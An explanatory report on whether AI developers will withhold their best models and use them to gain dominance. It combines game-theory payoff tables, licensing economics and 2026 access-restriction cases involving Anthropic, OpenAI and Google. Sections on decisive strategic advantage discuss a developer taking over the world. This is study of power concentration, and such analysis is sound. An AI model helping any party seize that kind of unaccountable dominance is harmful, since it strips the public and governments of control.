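# Access restriction and power concentration among AI developers: the game-theoretic arguments

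## What is the argument that AI developers will restrict access and gain dominance?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have so far earned most of their revenue by selling access to them. Members of the public subscribe to chatbots, and businesses pay by usage to connect their own software to the models through an API. Some writers expect this arrangement to end. They argue that once a model can do the work of skilled employees, its developer could earn more by using it in companies of its own than by selling access to outsiders. A developer that did this would have abilities that nobody else had, and in stronger versions of the argument, it would use them to gain a dominance that neither competitors nor governments could reverse.

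Access restriction is any decision by a developer to limit who may use a model, how much, or for what. Withholding is the strongest form, in which the developer uses the model but gives outsiders no access. The argument that withholding leads to dominance combines six premises from different authors.

1. Withholding pays better than selling. The developer earns more from its best model by using it than by charging others for it.
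2. Competition does not force the model onto the market. Rivals with comparable models hold back too, or their sales do little harm to the developer that withholds.
3. Exclusivity lasts long enough to matter. Copying, leaks and independent discovery do not bring the same ability to outsiders before the developer has gained a good deal from it.
4. The lead compounds. The developer turns its gains into further progress faster than others catch up.
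5. Economic dominance becomes political power.
6. Nobody can deter or stop it, whether a rival firm, a foreign state or the developer's own government.

The argument needs all six premises to hold, so their probabilities multiply. To use an invented figure, a reader who gives each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all six together about a 12 per cent chance (0.7⁶) and the first three about 34 per cent. These figures cover only this route to dominance, and a developer might also come to dominate while selling to everybody.

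### The ladder of access

A developer can take many positions between full secrecy and full openness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) treats openness as having several dimensions, since a developer can be open to different degrees about its code, data, safety techniques and goals. For the narrower question of who may use a model, five levels are enough.

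The most restrictive level of access is internal use only. Abramovitch (2026), in *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, wrote that AI companies already use unreleased models to develop the next generation and keep them in-house for longer than safety testing alone would explain, though he gave no figures. The second level is trusted access, the release of a model to vetted partners only, which several developers chose in 2026 for their strongest models or for those models' most dangerous functions. The third is finished products, such as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, which let the public use a model only in the ways the application permits. The fourth, API access, lets customers build their own products, including ones that compete with the developer's. The most open level is open weights, where the developer publishes the model's parameters, as the Chinese company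 DeepSeek did with its R1 model, and can no longer control who runs it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues that developers should choose the degree of openness by demonstrated safety, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release a model openly.

Most people who predict restriction expect developers to move from API access to something more restrictive, but they disagree about how far developers will go. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a 2026 newsletter essay, describes developers selling only finished products. Customers would still benefit from the best model, but software companies would lose an input they need to compete, which economists call foreclosure. Bayesian Investor's *A Business Model for AI* (2025) goes further for the most powerful models. It predicts that AI companies will own startups staffed almost entirely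 by AI and refuse to offer the same AI to companies they don't control. It expects such businesses to start outcompeting human-run ones in many industries sometime between 2028 and 2033.

### Where the argument came from

The idea that an AI developer could gain dominance predates the commercial argument for restricting access. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient to enable their holder "to achieve complete world domination". In the scenario that readers took from the book, a single AI improves itself so quickly that its project leaves everyone else behind. The lead comes from the speed of improvement, so it hardly matters whether the project ever sold anything. Bostrom's 2017 paper is closer to the present argument. In it, he pointed out that even brief exclusive possession of an idea can be profitable,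 for instance to someone who trades on the knowledge that a market-moving technology has just become feasible. He also counted as a point in favour of openness that it may keep a small group from monopolising the benefits of AI.

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) made hoarding discoveries central to the argument. Kokotajlo used "soft takeoff" to mean AI progress that resembles the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, with many projects advancing side by side. He argued that one project could still pull far ahead without innovating faster than all the others combined, which critics of the early scenario thought it would have to do. A project can use its own private discoveries plus everything that others make public, so the project with the most private discoveries has access to more than any other, even if it produces only a small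 share of the world's discoveries. He imagined the leading companies "going quiet" and living for some years on money from investors, parent companies or governments, and he put the chance that one project would gain the ability to take over the world at 30 per cent or more. His later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdrew a key step, the claim that such leads tend to persist, and listed lost sales revenue among the things that could let rivals overtake a hoarder.

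Once models became commercially useful, the argument shifted from world domination to business strategy. In a January 2025 comment reposted by Willison (2025), the pseudonymous essayist gwern suggested that much of the point of o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, was to produce training data for its successor, since every problem o1 solved could be used to train the next model. On that view, a model is valuable to its developer even before customers use it. In 2024, however, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had said that the models inside the labs were not far ahead of those the public could use for free, a remark Willison also recorded.

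A fuller exchange took place that April in the comments on Nesov (2025), *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a forum post about a different subject. Thane Ruthenis suggested that ending public access might be "convergent", meaning that developers with different aims would each do it once their models passed some level of capability. He gave two reasons. First, if a model is very useful for cyberattacks and users can still get around its safeguards, selling access would expose the developer to lawsuits and political pressure. Second, once it takes little skill to turn a model into a profitable business, a developer does better to hire a few bright people to start the business in-house and keep full ownership. He also mentioned a milder possibility, that developers would sell only to large, identity-checked customers. He expected some developers, such as DeepSeek, to keep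 offering public access for a time, with models that fell further and further behind.

Another commenter, johnswentworth, doubted that every developer would do this. He argued that building models and using them are separate skills, so it makes economic sense for one company to build and others to buy, and that greater capability does not obviously change this. He also thought that a single leading developer that kept selling would be enough to keep nearly the best models publicly available. A third participant doubted that the executives of AI companies understood other industries well enough to run startups in them. None of these people had data, and Ruthenis offered his scenario as something he could "maybe see". The dispute is over whether withholding would suit every developer, which someone can deny while granting that it might suit one.

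In a variant of this argument, customers pay developers to restrict other people's access to AI. *What working on AI safety taught me about B2B SaaS sales* raised the question of who would do this. A large software company might, for example, if it wanted the only automated programmers on the market. A commenter answered that there are too many AI companies for such a deal to cover them all, and that a developer trying to capture as much of the economy as possible would rather sell to anyone who wants to buy.

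The 2026 essays give a more precise reason why withholding access would be profitable. Abramovitch observed that in fields such as financial trading, an edge loses value as more firms gain it. When a second firm learns to exploit the same mispricing, competition between the two shrinks the total profit they share. If a model's usefulness works this way, a developer that sells access reduces the value of what it is selling. How much of the economy resembles trading in this respect is a separate question, and Abramovitch gives much less argument for his second example, drug discovery.

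Big Technology's rule of thumb is that a developer should sell its models at a high markup when one or two leaders are far ahead, and sell products built on the models when several developers are level. Withholding the best model makes most sense for a developer with a narrow lead, which can then build products that competitors using older models cannot match. The essay concedes that this would probably demolish API revenue, and reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just disavowed the idea. If the rule is right, it weakens the argument that restricting access leads to dominance, because withholding is most attractive when the lead is small, and rivals can close a small lead soonest.

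### Three kinds of dominance

Writers on this subject shift readily between outcomes of very different scale. The mildest is market power, the ability to keep prices above the competitive level or to keep rivals out of a line of business. A firm can have market power without restricting access to AI. *A plausible AI economic scenario* describes "superstar firms" that come to provide most transport in the United States, for example, or dominate healthcare in Europe. In this scenario, individuals everywhere still have superhuman models, but they cannot compete because they cannot deploy those models at the same scale.

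A decisive economic advantage is a lead that economic feedback widens until rivals can no longer catch up. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines whether a state could gain one. If AI can replace human labour, a country can spend its output on more labour, which produces more output, so the larger economy may also grow faster. Forethought tentatively concluded that the leading AI country could probably outgrow everyone else, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. It judged this less likely for a single company, but still "strikingly plausible".

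Decisive strategic advantage, the strongest of these outcomes, is an ability that its holder may not use. Kokotajlo noted that those who have it may be too cautious or too ethical to try to take over the world, or may try and fail. He also reported that Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had criticised his original post, found it plausible that a major nation could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but did not think the same of a corporation. Kokotajlo replied that a corporation need not fight a government if it can gain control of one through lobbying and activism backed by better technology. A firm therefore depends more than a state on turning wealth into political power, because a state already has an army and a legal system.

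The weaker conclusions need fewer premises. High profits require only that withholding access is profitable, that competitors do not eliminate that profit, and that exclusivity lasts long enough for the developer to recoup the sales it gave up. A firm may dominate a market even without these conditions, as the superstar firms illustrate. Decisive economic advantage requires the lead to compound. It also depends partly on the last premise, since a government that broke up the leading firm or taxed away its gains would interrupt the feedback. Only decisive strategic advantage depends on all six premises, and even then a military breakthrough could substitute for economic dominance.

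### The choice as a game

Whether competition forces a model onto the market depends on what each developer expects the others to do, and game theory is the study of such situations. A player is anyone who makes their own choice. johnswentworth objected to talk of what "labs" will do because each company decides for itself, so "labs" are not an actor. A payoff is what a player gets from a given combination of choices. The table shows two developers with equally good models, each of which either sells access or withholds it. The payoffs are invented and stand for yearly profit in billions of dollars.

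| | B sells | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A sells** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 8, B gets 2 |
| **A withholds** | A gets 2, B gets 8 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

If both developers sell access, competition drives the price down towards the cost of running the models. If only one sells, it gets all the customers, and those customers compete with the other developer's in-house businesses. If both withhold access, they share an advantage over everyone else.

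A player's best response is the choice that has the highest payoff, given what the other player does. Selling is A's best response in both cases, since A gets 3 rather than 2 if B sells, and 8 rather than 6 if B withholds. This makes selling a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best response to everything the other player might do. By symmetry, selling is dominant for B as well, so both sell. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own.

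Yet both would be better off getting 6 than 3. They could promise each other to withhold, but each would gain by breaking the promise, and each knows the other would too. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit all sides fails because one side could not be trusted to keep it later.

Different payoffs change the result. Suppose that a lone seller earns 5 instead of 8, because few customers need the very best model, and that a lone withholder earns 4 instead of 2, because its own businesses do well even against competitors with good AI. Withholding is then the best response whatever the other developer does, so both withhold without any promise. We can therefore conclude little from the fact that AI developers compete. The outcome depends on how much a rival's sales reduce the value of keeping a model in-house, and how much a developer can earn as the only seller.

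### How this differs from a race over safety

Game theory entered the debate about AI mostly through models of a race, in which developers compete to be first to build a very powerful system and each decides how much care to take. Bostrom's 2017 paper describes how competitors may accept a higher risk of catastrophe to go faster, and how, in a tight race, winning may become incompatible with any safety measure that slows development or reduces performance. The game of selling and withholding begins after the system is finished, when its developer decides who may use it. This choice is separate from the choice about safety, since a careful developer might sell access widely or keep the system to itself, and so might a reckless one.

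Decisions about access and safety affect each other. Bostrom worried that openness about code and science would bring competitors closer together in the race, which implies that secrecy could give a leader more time for precautions. But secrecy could also lead to less safety testing. Bayesian Investor argues that a developer has less reason to fear careless or malicious users when only trusted employees use its model, so it can get by with less testing, and lists this among the attractions of keeping the best models in-house.

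## How have developers restricted access so far, and why?

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each launched at least one model that only selected organisations could use at first. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both reached ordinary customers after 13 days, but some of the strongest cybersecurity functions stayed limited to vetted partners for longer. Developers have also restricted supply to customers that a competitor had bought or was about to buy. Anthropic cut back its supply to the programming tool Windsurf in 2025, and OpenAI announced in 2026 that it would stop supplying another programming tool, Cursor.

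### Mythos and Daybreak

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Hackers can use such flaws to break into computer networks unless defenders learn of them first and repair them. Anthropic gave access only to a small group of companies. Anton Leicht noted in *Cut Off*, an essay on access to advanced AI, that these partners were all American corporations, which left out cybersecurity start-ups and allied governments.

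OpenAI also had a model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with reportedly similar abilities. It usually released models more broadly and could have sold this one to everyone Anthropic had turned away, but it chose a limited release through its Daybreak programme. Both developers held back, as the argument for dominance requires, but this is weak evidence that they did so for profit. Both models posed the same danger, and a company that sold such a tool to anyone who wanted it would have taken the blame for the first serious attack.

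Ordinary users waited about two months for a related model. In early June, Anthropic announced Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and described Fable 5 as a safer version of Mythos for general use.

### The June directive

Within days, on 12 June, a US government directive barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by taking both models offline for everyone, including American customers. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order that let federal officials examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. The order described participation as voluntary, and officials had not finished working out the procedure.

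Two weeks later, the Associated Press journalist Matt O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that the government had lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5, so Anthropic could offer it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 remained unavailable. It was meant to be the safer of the two, but it was for the general public, while Mythos was going only to vetted organisations. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, nevertheless saw no factual basis for the restrictions. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, a major backer of Anthropic, and found no risk beyond those already posed by publicly available models, including Chinese ones. By 1 September, Anthropic had released a successor, Fable 5.1.

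On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 came back, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 unnamed customers, all approved by the Trump administration. OpenAI said that the administration had asked for the restriction and that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold. But it acknowledged that unforeseen dangers might arise, especially if users combined the model with other tools. It also objected to government approval of customers becoming the long-term default. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

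The government asked OpenAI for a restricted launch only two weeks after its directive to Anthropic, which suggests that officials were worried about powerful models more generally. Punishment is another possible motive for the directive, because Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the administration, which had designated it a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war. The two companies were also treated differently. OpenAI negotiated a limited launch in advance, while Anthropic had to withdraw products that people were already using.

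### Astra and Argon

OpenAI restricted access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities more tightly than access to the model itself. On 1 September it classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Two days later OpenAI began supplying the model to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users and API customers were due to get it within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, but OpenAI planned to loosen those safeguards for more users through Daybreak.

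Google briefly restricted the whole model. On 30 September it announced Gemini 4 Argon but said it would withhold the model from the public for now, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Outsiders got access mainly through Fairwind, Google's security programme. Fairwind had more than 650 partners, but Diario TI's *Google reserva el primer acceso a Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that only some of them received Argon, with priority for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technology platforms. Partners had to keep records of how they used the model and could not share or resell access. Without the ban on resale, a single partner could have undone the restriction by selling access to everyone else.

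Google said it wanted defenders to find and fix flaws in their software before it released Argon more widely. Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled* reported that the company was also working on safeguards against the model's use in cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon. In one project, Argon agents found savings that freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory across Google's data centres.

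On 13 October, Google's Koray Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Only paying subscribers got consumer access, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*, but businesses anywhere in the world could now build on Argon through the paid API. Google reserved a version with specialised cyber capabilities for vetted defenders, and The News International's *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* reported that Google would admit hundreds of new partners to Fairwind.

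### Windsurf and Cursor

Both cases involve coding tools that use AI models from several developers. The tools' makers pay for access to the models through an API, and the tools compete with the developers' own products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models at short notice, while the press was reporting that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to reserve it for lasting partnerships. OpenAI's purchase fell through. Another AI company, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July, and Windsurf regained its access to Claude.

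The dispute over Cursor began when SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the tool's maker on 14 August 2026. SpaceX already owned xAI, whose Grok models compete with OpenAI's, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had been in conflict with OpenAI's leadership for years. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on 28 August, OpenAI proposed to stop supplying Cursor with its models on 12 November and said it would not provide future ones.

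OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not trust SpaceX to obey its terms of service. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explained that the violation was distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI could cancel its contract with Cursor only within a limited period after a change of ownership. It would have had to give notice in that period even if it merely wanted better terms, so the notice alone does not prove that OpenAI wanted to leave.

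The cutoff would have done Cursor limited harm. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI accounted for about 5 per cent of user traffic. Customers could also have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor by paying OpenAI directly or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Truell objected more on principle. He wrote that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", which a supplier is not if it chooses customers by who owns them. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown, by contrast, promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, even though Cursor now belonged to a competitor.

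OpenAI extended access on 12 November instead of cutting it off, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. Ana Maria Constantin reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026) that the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, would carry the entire GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said that the deal strengthened protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by the two teams had made it possible.

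Neither side disclosed the financial terms, as Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) noted, and OpenAI did not describe the protections in detail. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relayed TechCrunch's speculation that OpenAI may have wanted revenue from a popular programming tool before going public, and that SpaceX may hope to rent computing capacity to OpenAI. SpaceX reportedly already receives $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic for such capacity. If that figure is right, Anthropic's dependence on SpaceX, Cursor's new owner, for chips may help explain why it was generous to Cursor in 2026 after being strict with Windsurf in 2025.

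### Leicht's three pressures

Leicht wrote *Cut Off* after the launches of Mythos and Daybreak but before the June directive. He argued that three pressures would make access to the best models scarce, and none of them requires a developer to seek dominance.

The first is security, which for Leicht includes both misuse and copying. A developer that fears misuse will serve defenders first, then customers it has checked, and the general public perhaps only once the model is no longer the most advanced. A developer that fears copying will check customers' identities more strictly and limit what they can do by default. Leicht considers copying a commercial threat because, if competitors can distil a model within about six months, its developer has only those months to earn back the cost of research.

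The second pressure is a shortage of computing power. A traditional software company can supply one more customer at almost no cost, so it gains from every new market. An AI model needs computing power for each request, so a developer with too few chips can serve a new customer only by taking capacity from others. Leicht did not expect falling costs to solve this. Mythos's abilities may become cheap within a year, but the best model available at any given time has been getting more expensive to run, and competing firms need the best one. He expected scarce capacity to go to the customers who could earn the most from it, and possibly to American firms ahead of foreign ones.

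The third is government involvement. Leicht expected the United States to begin with real security concerns and later use its control over access for other purposes. For example, an intelligence agency might want to exploit the software flaws a model finds before anyone repairs them, or the White House might use access as leverage in trade talks.

Part of Leicht's forecast came true over the following months. The government intervened, first against foreign users, and new models went to trusted defenders before anyone else. Leicht also expected most people to get only finished products for a while, with unlimited API access for everyone only after the next generation of models had entered the same process. That has not happened so far. GPT-5.6 and Argon reached the public in 13 days, and Argon went straight to the API. But Leicht was describing a future in which models are more dangerous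 and chips scarcer, so these two releases are only weak evidence against his forecast.

### Telling the motives apart

A start-up that applied for access to Mythos in April and didn't get it would have had the same experience whether Anthropic feared hackers, lacked chips, had orders from the US government or wanted the market for itself. But the four motives lead to different expectations about how a restriction develops, and the table compares them on four things that outsiders can at least partly observe.

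| Motive | How long does it last? | Who loses access? | Does it matter whether the developer sells competing products? | What happens to in-house use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Until safeguards work or defenders have repaired the flaws | Anyone the developer cannot vet | No | It may continue, but under tighter controls if the model itself could cause harm |
| Scarce computing power | Until new capacity arrives | Heavy users and those who pay least | No | It competes with customers for the same chips |
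| State order | Until the state withdraws it | Whomever the state names | No | It depends on the order |
| Commercial advantage | As long as the lead lasts | Rivals and the companies they own | Yes | It grows, above all in customers' lines of business |

GPT-5.6 is the clearest case. OpenAI said the government had asked for the restriction. Officials approved the customers, and OpenAI complied while criticising the process. A commercial motive is unlikely, because OpenAI released the model to everyone 13 days later, and a developer could hardly build a business on such a short period of exclusivity.

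Argon's 13-day restriction fits Google's explanation that defenders needed a head start. A chip shortage explains it less well, because Google launched the API at an introductory price of $2 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), half of what it planned to charge later. A company desperately short of chips would have no reason to attract extra demand. Google used Argon in-house during and after the restriction, but the examples it gave were improvements to its own software and data centres rather than moves into its customers' lines of business.

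Neither case provides much evidence about what a developer with a large lead would do. Argon was reportedly about level with Astra on one independent index, and some people at Google had feared that it would not match rival models. Mythos is more informative, because Anthropic kept a leading model from the public for months. But Anthropic offered the public a safer version in June, so the restriction lasted about as long as one would expect if safety were the reason.

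The signs of rivalry are much stronger for Windsurf and Cursor, where developers singled out a company because of who owned it or was about to. A wish to protect Codex does not explain OpenAI's decision about Cursor very well, since OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years, even while selling competing products. The difference in August was Cursor's new owner. OpenAI's fear that SpaceX would copy its models is both a security concern and a commercial one. The December agreement fits either reading, since its protections for outputs address the risk of copying and its timing fits a company that wanted revenue. However, OpenAI would probably not have added Astra to Cursor if it had mainly wanted to deprive a competing tool of its models.

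Windsurf is harder to classify because Kaplan gave two reasons, and both could be true. A developer short of capacity has to turn somebody away, and it will naturally choose a customer that is about to join a competitor.

Developers deny that they plan to keep their best models to themselves. Altman did so in July 2026, OpenAI objected in June to lasting government control over its customers, and in its August statement about Cursor it still said it cared deeply about broad availability for developers. These statements are weak evidence, because a company that intended to stop selling in a few years would also have reason to reassure the businesses that pay for its models today. Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence. The December agreement therefore counts for more than any of the denials, since OpenAI gave a tool owned by one of its fiercest competitors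 access to its most advanced model.

This record is also incomplete in a way that favours the developers, because it contains models they chose to announce. A company that wanted to profit from a model in secret would have no need to announce it. Developers usually explain safety restrictions publicly, because they want credit for their caution and need partners to apply for access. So the public cases could all have innocent explanations even if some developers were withholding other models for commercial reasons.

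## When does keeping a model pay better than selling access to it?

A developer with the best model can make money by selling API access, selling finished products or using the model in its own businesses. Keeping the model pays better if those businesses gain more from exclusive use than customers would pay for access.

### The shrinking edge

In *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, Abramovitch argues for in-house use by ruling out other ways for AI companies to become profitable. Investors have let these companies run at a loss, but Abramovitch thinks there is only about one more round of funding before they must make a profit. Cutting research would leave a company behind its competitors, and raising prices is hard when customers can switch easily and open-source competitors catch up within 6 to 12 months. Abramovitch's main example of in-house use is quantitative trading.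 The industry earns about $200 billion a year in net trading revenue, a few firms make as much as $50 billion each, and many employees of AI companies used to work at such firms.

Abramovitch claims that the total value of a trading edge is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. Suppose a mispricing is worth $100 million a year to one firm. Together, two firms would make $50 million a year from it, and ten would make $10 million. A developer that sold the edge to ten firms would therefore collect only $10 million a year even if it took everything they earned from it.

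Inverse proportion is a steep decline to assume. In a textbook market where identical firms choose how much to sell and demand falls in a straight line, two firms together earn 89 per cent of a monopolist's profit, and ten earn 33 per cent. If the firms compete on price alone, profit disappears with just two of them. Abramovitch offers no data to show which of these cases trading resembles, but total profit falls as firms are added in all of them.

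A seller can limit the damage by making the information vague. Cespa (2007), in *Information Sales and Insider Trading with Long-lived Information*, compared an analyst who sells what she knows about a company with an insider who trades on it. Buyers of a vague signal each interpret it a little differently and trade cautiously. If the market opens only once, the analyst's best choice of vagueness makes prices exactly as informative as a single insider would. But Cespa's formula for what buyers will pay implies that she earns at most half of the insider's expected profit, because the buyers dislike risk and may misread the signal.

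Selling becomes harder when the information stays useful for longer. After selling one signal, the analyst gains by selling a better one later, which makes the first partly obsolete, so she makes the first signal worse. An insider who keeps the information has no competitors and can trade slowly. An AI developer that keeps releasing better models has a milder form of the analyst's problem, because API customers pay by use and can move to the new model without wasting a large purchase.

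Keeping a model in-house could also be profitable in industries other than finance. A developer whose model could write any program might sell access for a tiny sum per line of code, or it might use the model to write programs itself and charge what software companies charge. It could start as a contractor and later sell one product to many clients. Keeping the model in-house would also give competitors less to copy and criminals less to misuse. However, if customers were making fortunes from cheap tokens, the developer could raise its price instead of taking over their business.

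### The licensing calculation

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gave the classic reason for keeping an invention. Without legal protection, a buyer of information can reproduce it at little or no cost, so the owner keeps a monopoly only by being its sole user. Arrow added that this monopoly may not be worth much, since others may be better at exploiting the information. API access weakens the argument for secrecy, because customers receive a model's answers but not its parameters. This makes the developer more like an inventor with a patent, and economists have studied when such an inventor should license a competitor.

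In this example with invented numbers, two firms make the same product at a cost of 60 per unit. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each firm chooses the most profitable quantity given the other's output. Then one of them, the developer, builds an AI model that lowers the unit cost to 40. A firm with unit cost *a* whose competitor has unit cost *b* produces (100 − 2*a* + *b*)/3 units, and its profit is the square of that number.

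If the developer keeps the model, it makes 26.7 units and its competitor makes 6.7. The price is 66.7, and the developer earns 711 while the competitor earns 44.

Alternatively, the developer can license the model for a flat fee. Both firms then have a cost of 40, make 20 units and earn 400. The competitor would have earned 44 without the licence, so it will pay up to 356. A fee of 356 brings the developer's total to 756, which more than makes up for losing its cost advantage.

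The developer earns even more by charging a royalty of 20 per unit. The competitor saves 20 on each unit but pays the same amount in royalties, so its cost stays at 60. Both firms therefore produce as much as before, at the same price. The developer still earns 711 from its own sales and also collects 20 on each of the competitor's 6.7 units, for a total of 844.

If a stronger model lowers the developer's cost to 20, the developer earns 1,600 by keeping it. The competitor's cost is still 60, so it can no longer sell at a profit. Selling access for a flat fee would let the competitor back into the market, and the developer's total would fall to 1,422. A royalty of 40 would leave the competitor's cost at 60 and its output at zero, so the developer would earn the same 1,600 as if it had kept the model.

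| Developer's profit (illustration) | Model lowers cost from 60 to 40 | Model lowers cost from 60 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the model | 711 | 1,600 |
| Sells a licence for a flat fee | 756 | 1,422 |
| Charges a royalty equal to the saving | 844 | 1,600 |

In this example, selling metered access is therefore always at least as profitable as keeping the model. If the developer charges a royalty equal to what the competitor saves by using the model, the competitor is no more of a threat than before, and any royalties it pays are extra income.

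Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *On the Licensing of Innovations*, found that under flat fees firms would not license major innovations, though equally efficient firms would tend to license minor ones. Kamien and Tauman (1986), in *Fees versus royalties and the private value of a patent*, found that an inventor outside the industry earns more from a flat fee than from a royalty. Wang (1998), in *Fee versus royalty licensing in a Cournot duopoly model*, showed that a royalty can be better for a patent holder that also competes in the market, because it preserves the holder's cost advantage.

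*Licensing with capacity constraint* (Colombo, Filippini and Sen, 2020) gives formulas for the unit costs at which the developer's best choice changes. With the numbers used here, licensing for a flat fee pays better than keeping the model as long as the model leaves the unit cost above 33.3. Below that, keeping the model pays better than a flat fee, but a royalty still pays better than either until the cost falls to 20. At 20 or less, the invention is what economists call drastic, meaning that even a monopolist would set its price no higher than the competitor's old cost. The developer then has the market to itself and gains nothing by licensing.

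API access charged by the token works much like a royalty, and an unlimited subscription is closer to a flat fee, so a developer that competes with its own customers has a reason to charge by use. The tie in profit between selling and withholding a drastic innovation matters more for the argument about dominance, because that argument concerns models good enough to drive competitors out. A developer with such a model gives up no profit in this market by withholding it, so even a small disadvantage of selling would make withholding the better choice.

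The example also depends on the customer competing directly with the developer, which most customers don't do. A hospital that uses a model to write up patient notes takes no business from a developer that runs no hospitals, so the developer's only cost in selling to it is the computing power.

### Does owning the customer's business add anything?

Antitrust economists have long argued about why the sole supplier of an essential input would refuse to sell it. The view they associate with the Chicago School, especially Robert Bork and Richard Posner, is that the supplier usually has no reason to refuse. There is only one monopoly profit to be made in the final market, and the supplier can collect it through the price of the input. Suppose that many firms can't make the product from the earlier example without the model, and that the only cost of making each unit is the 40 it takes to run the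 model. A monopolist would make 30 units, sell them at 70 and earn 900. If the firms compete fiercely enough to sell at cost, the developer can charge them 70 per unit, including the running cost, and earn the same 900 without owning any of them.

The weak point of this view is a commitment problem. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) explains it with the example of a patent. Each licence is worth more if there are few others. Once the inventor has sold some licences, selling another benefits the inventor at the expense of earlier buyers. Buyers who expect this will pay less from the start.

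In the example, the developer would like to sell two customers enough access for 15 units each and charge each customer the 450 it would earn. But once the first has agreed, the developer and the second customer can gain by secretly agreeing on 22.5 units. The price then falls to 62.5. After costs, the second customer's sales bring in 506 instead of 450, while the first customer's bring in only 338, less than the 450 it paid for access. Both customers can foresee this, so neither will accept the original offer. The only believable deals give each customer 20 units, and the developer earns 800 in total. With ten customers, it would earn only about 298.

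Hart and Tirole (1990), in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure*, showed that a supplier can solve the problem by merging with one of its customers. A developer that owns one of these businesses has no reason to supply the others, because every unit they sold would lower the price its own business gets. It supplies only its own business and earns the full 900. The incentive to withhold access is strongest when many customers compete closely.

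Another remedy is for the developer to commit to one public price for everyone. If it could do so, it would charge its ten customers 70 per unit and earn about 818, most of what it would get by withholding. Rey and Tirole note that laws against treating customers differently can perversely help a monopolist keep this commitment, because they stop it from offering secret discounts. AI developers already publish their API prices, but a private discount for a large customer would bring back some of the problem.

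A supplier can favour its own business without cutting competitors off. Large American airlines used to own the computer systems through which travel agents booked flights. Smaller airlines reportedly paid a lot to be listed and appeared where agents were unlikely to look, until a regulator tried to impose equal treatment in 1984. An AI developer could likewise sell competitors a slower or weaker model and keep the best one for its own products.

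### What can tip the balance towards keeping

Competition from other models lowers the price a developer can charge, but it does not necessarily make withholding more profitable. In the licensing example with the new cost at 40, if another AI company sells a slightly worse model without any markup, the competitor's cost falls from 60 to 50. The developer would then earn 544 by keeping its model, down from 711, because it faces a stronger competitor whatever it does. It would earn more by licensing the better model, 678 in total, even though it can charge a royalty of only 10. Hart and Tirole reached the same conclusion for suppliers in general. When a customer can turn to another supplier, an integrated firm does best to match that supplier's offer at a slightly lower price.

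If the other company's model is just as good, the royalty falls to zero and the developer earns 400 whether it sells or not. In *Up the Stack*, a 2026 essay on the business of AI, Narayanan and Kapur expect the industry to end up close to this. They argue that the leading models are so similar and so easy to swap that competition will push the price of tokens towards the cost of producing them. Selling access then brings in so little that the developer might as well keep the model if selling has any other cost.

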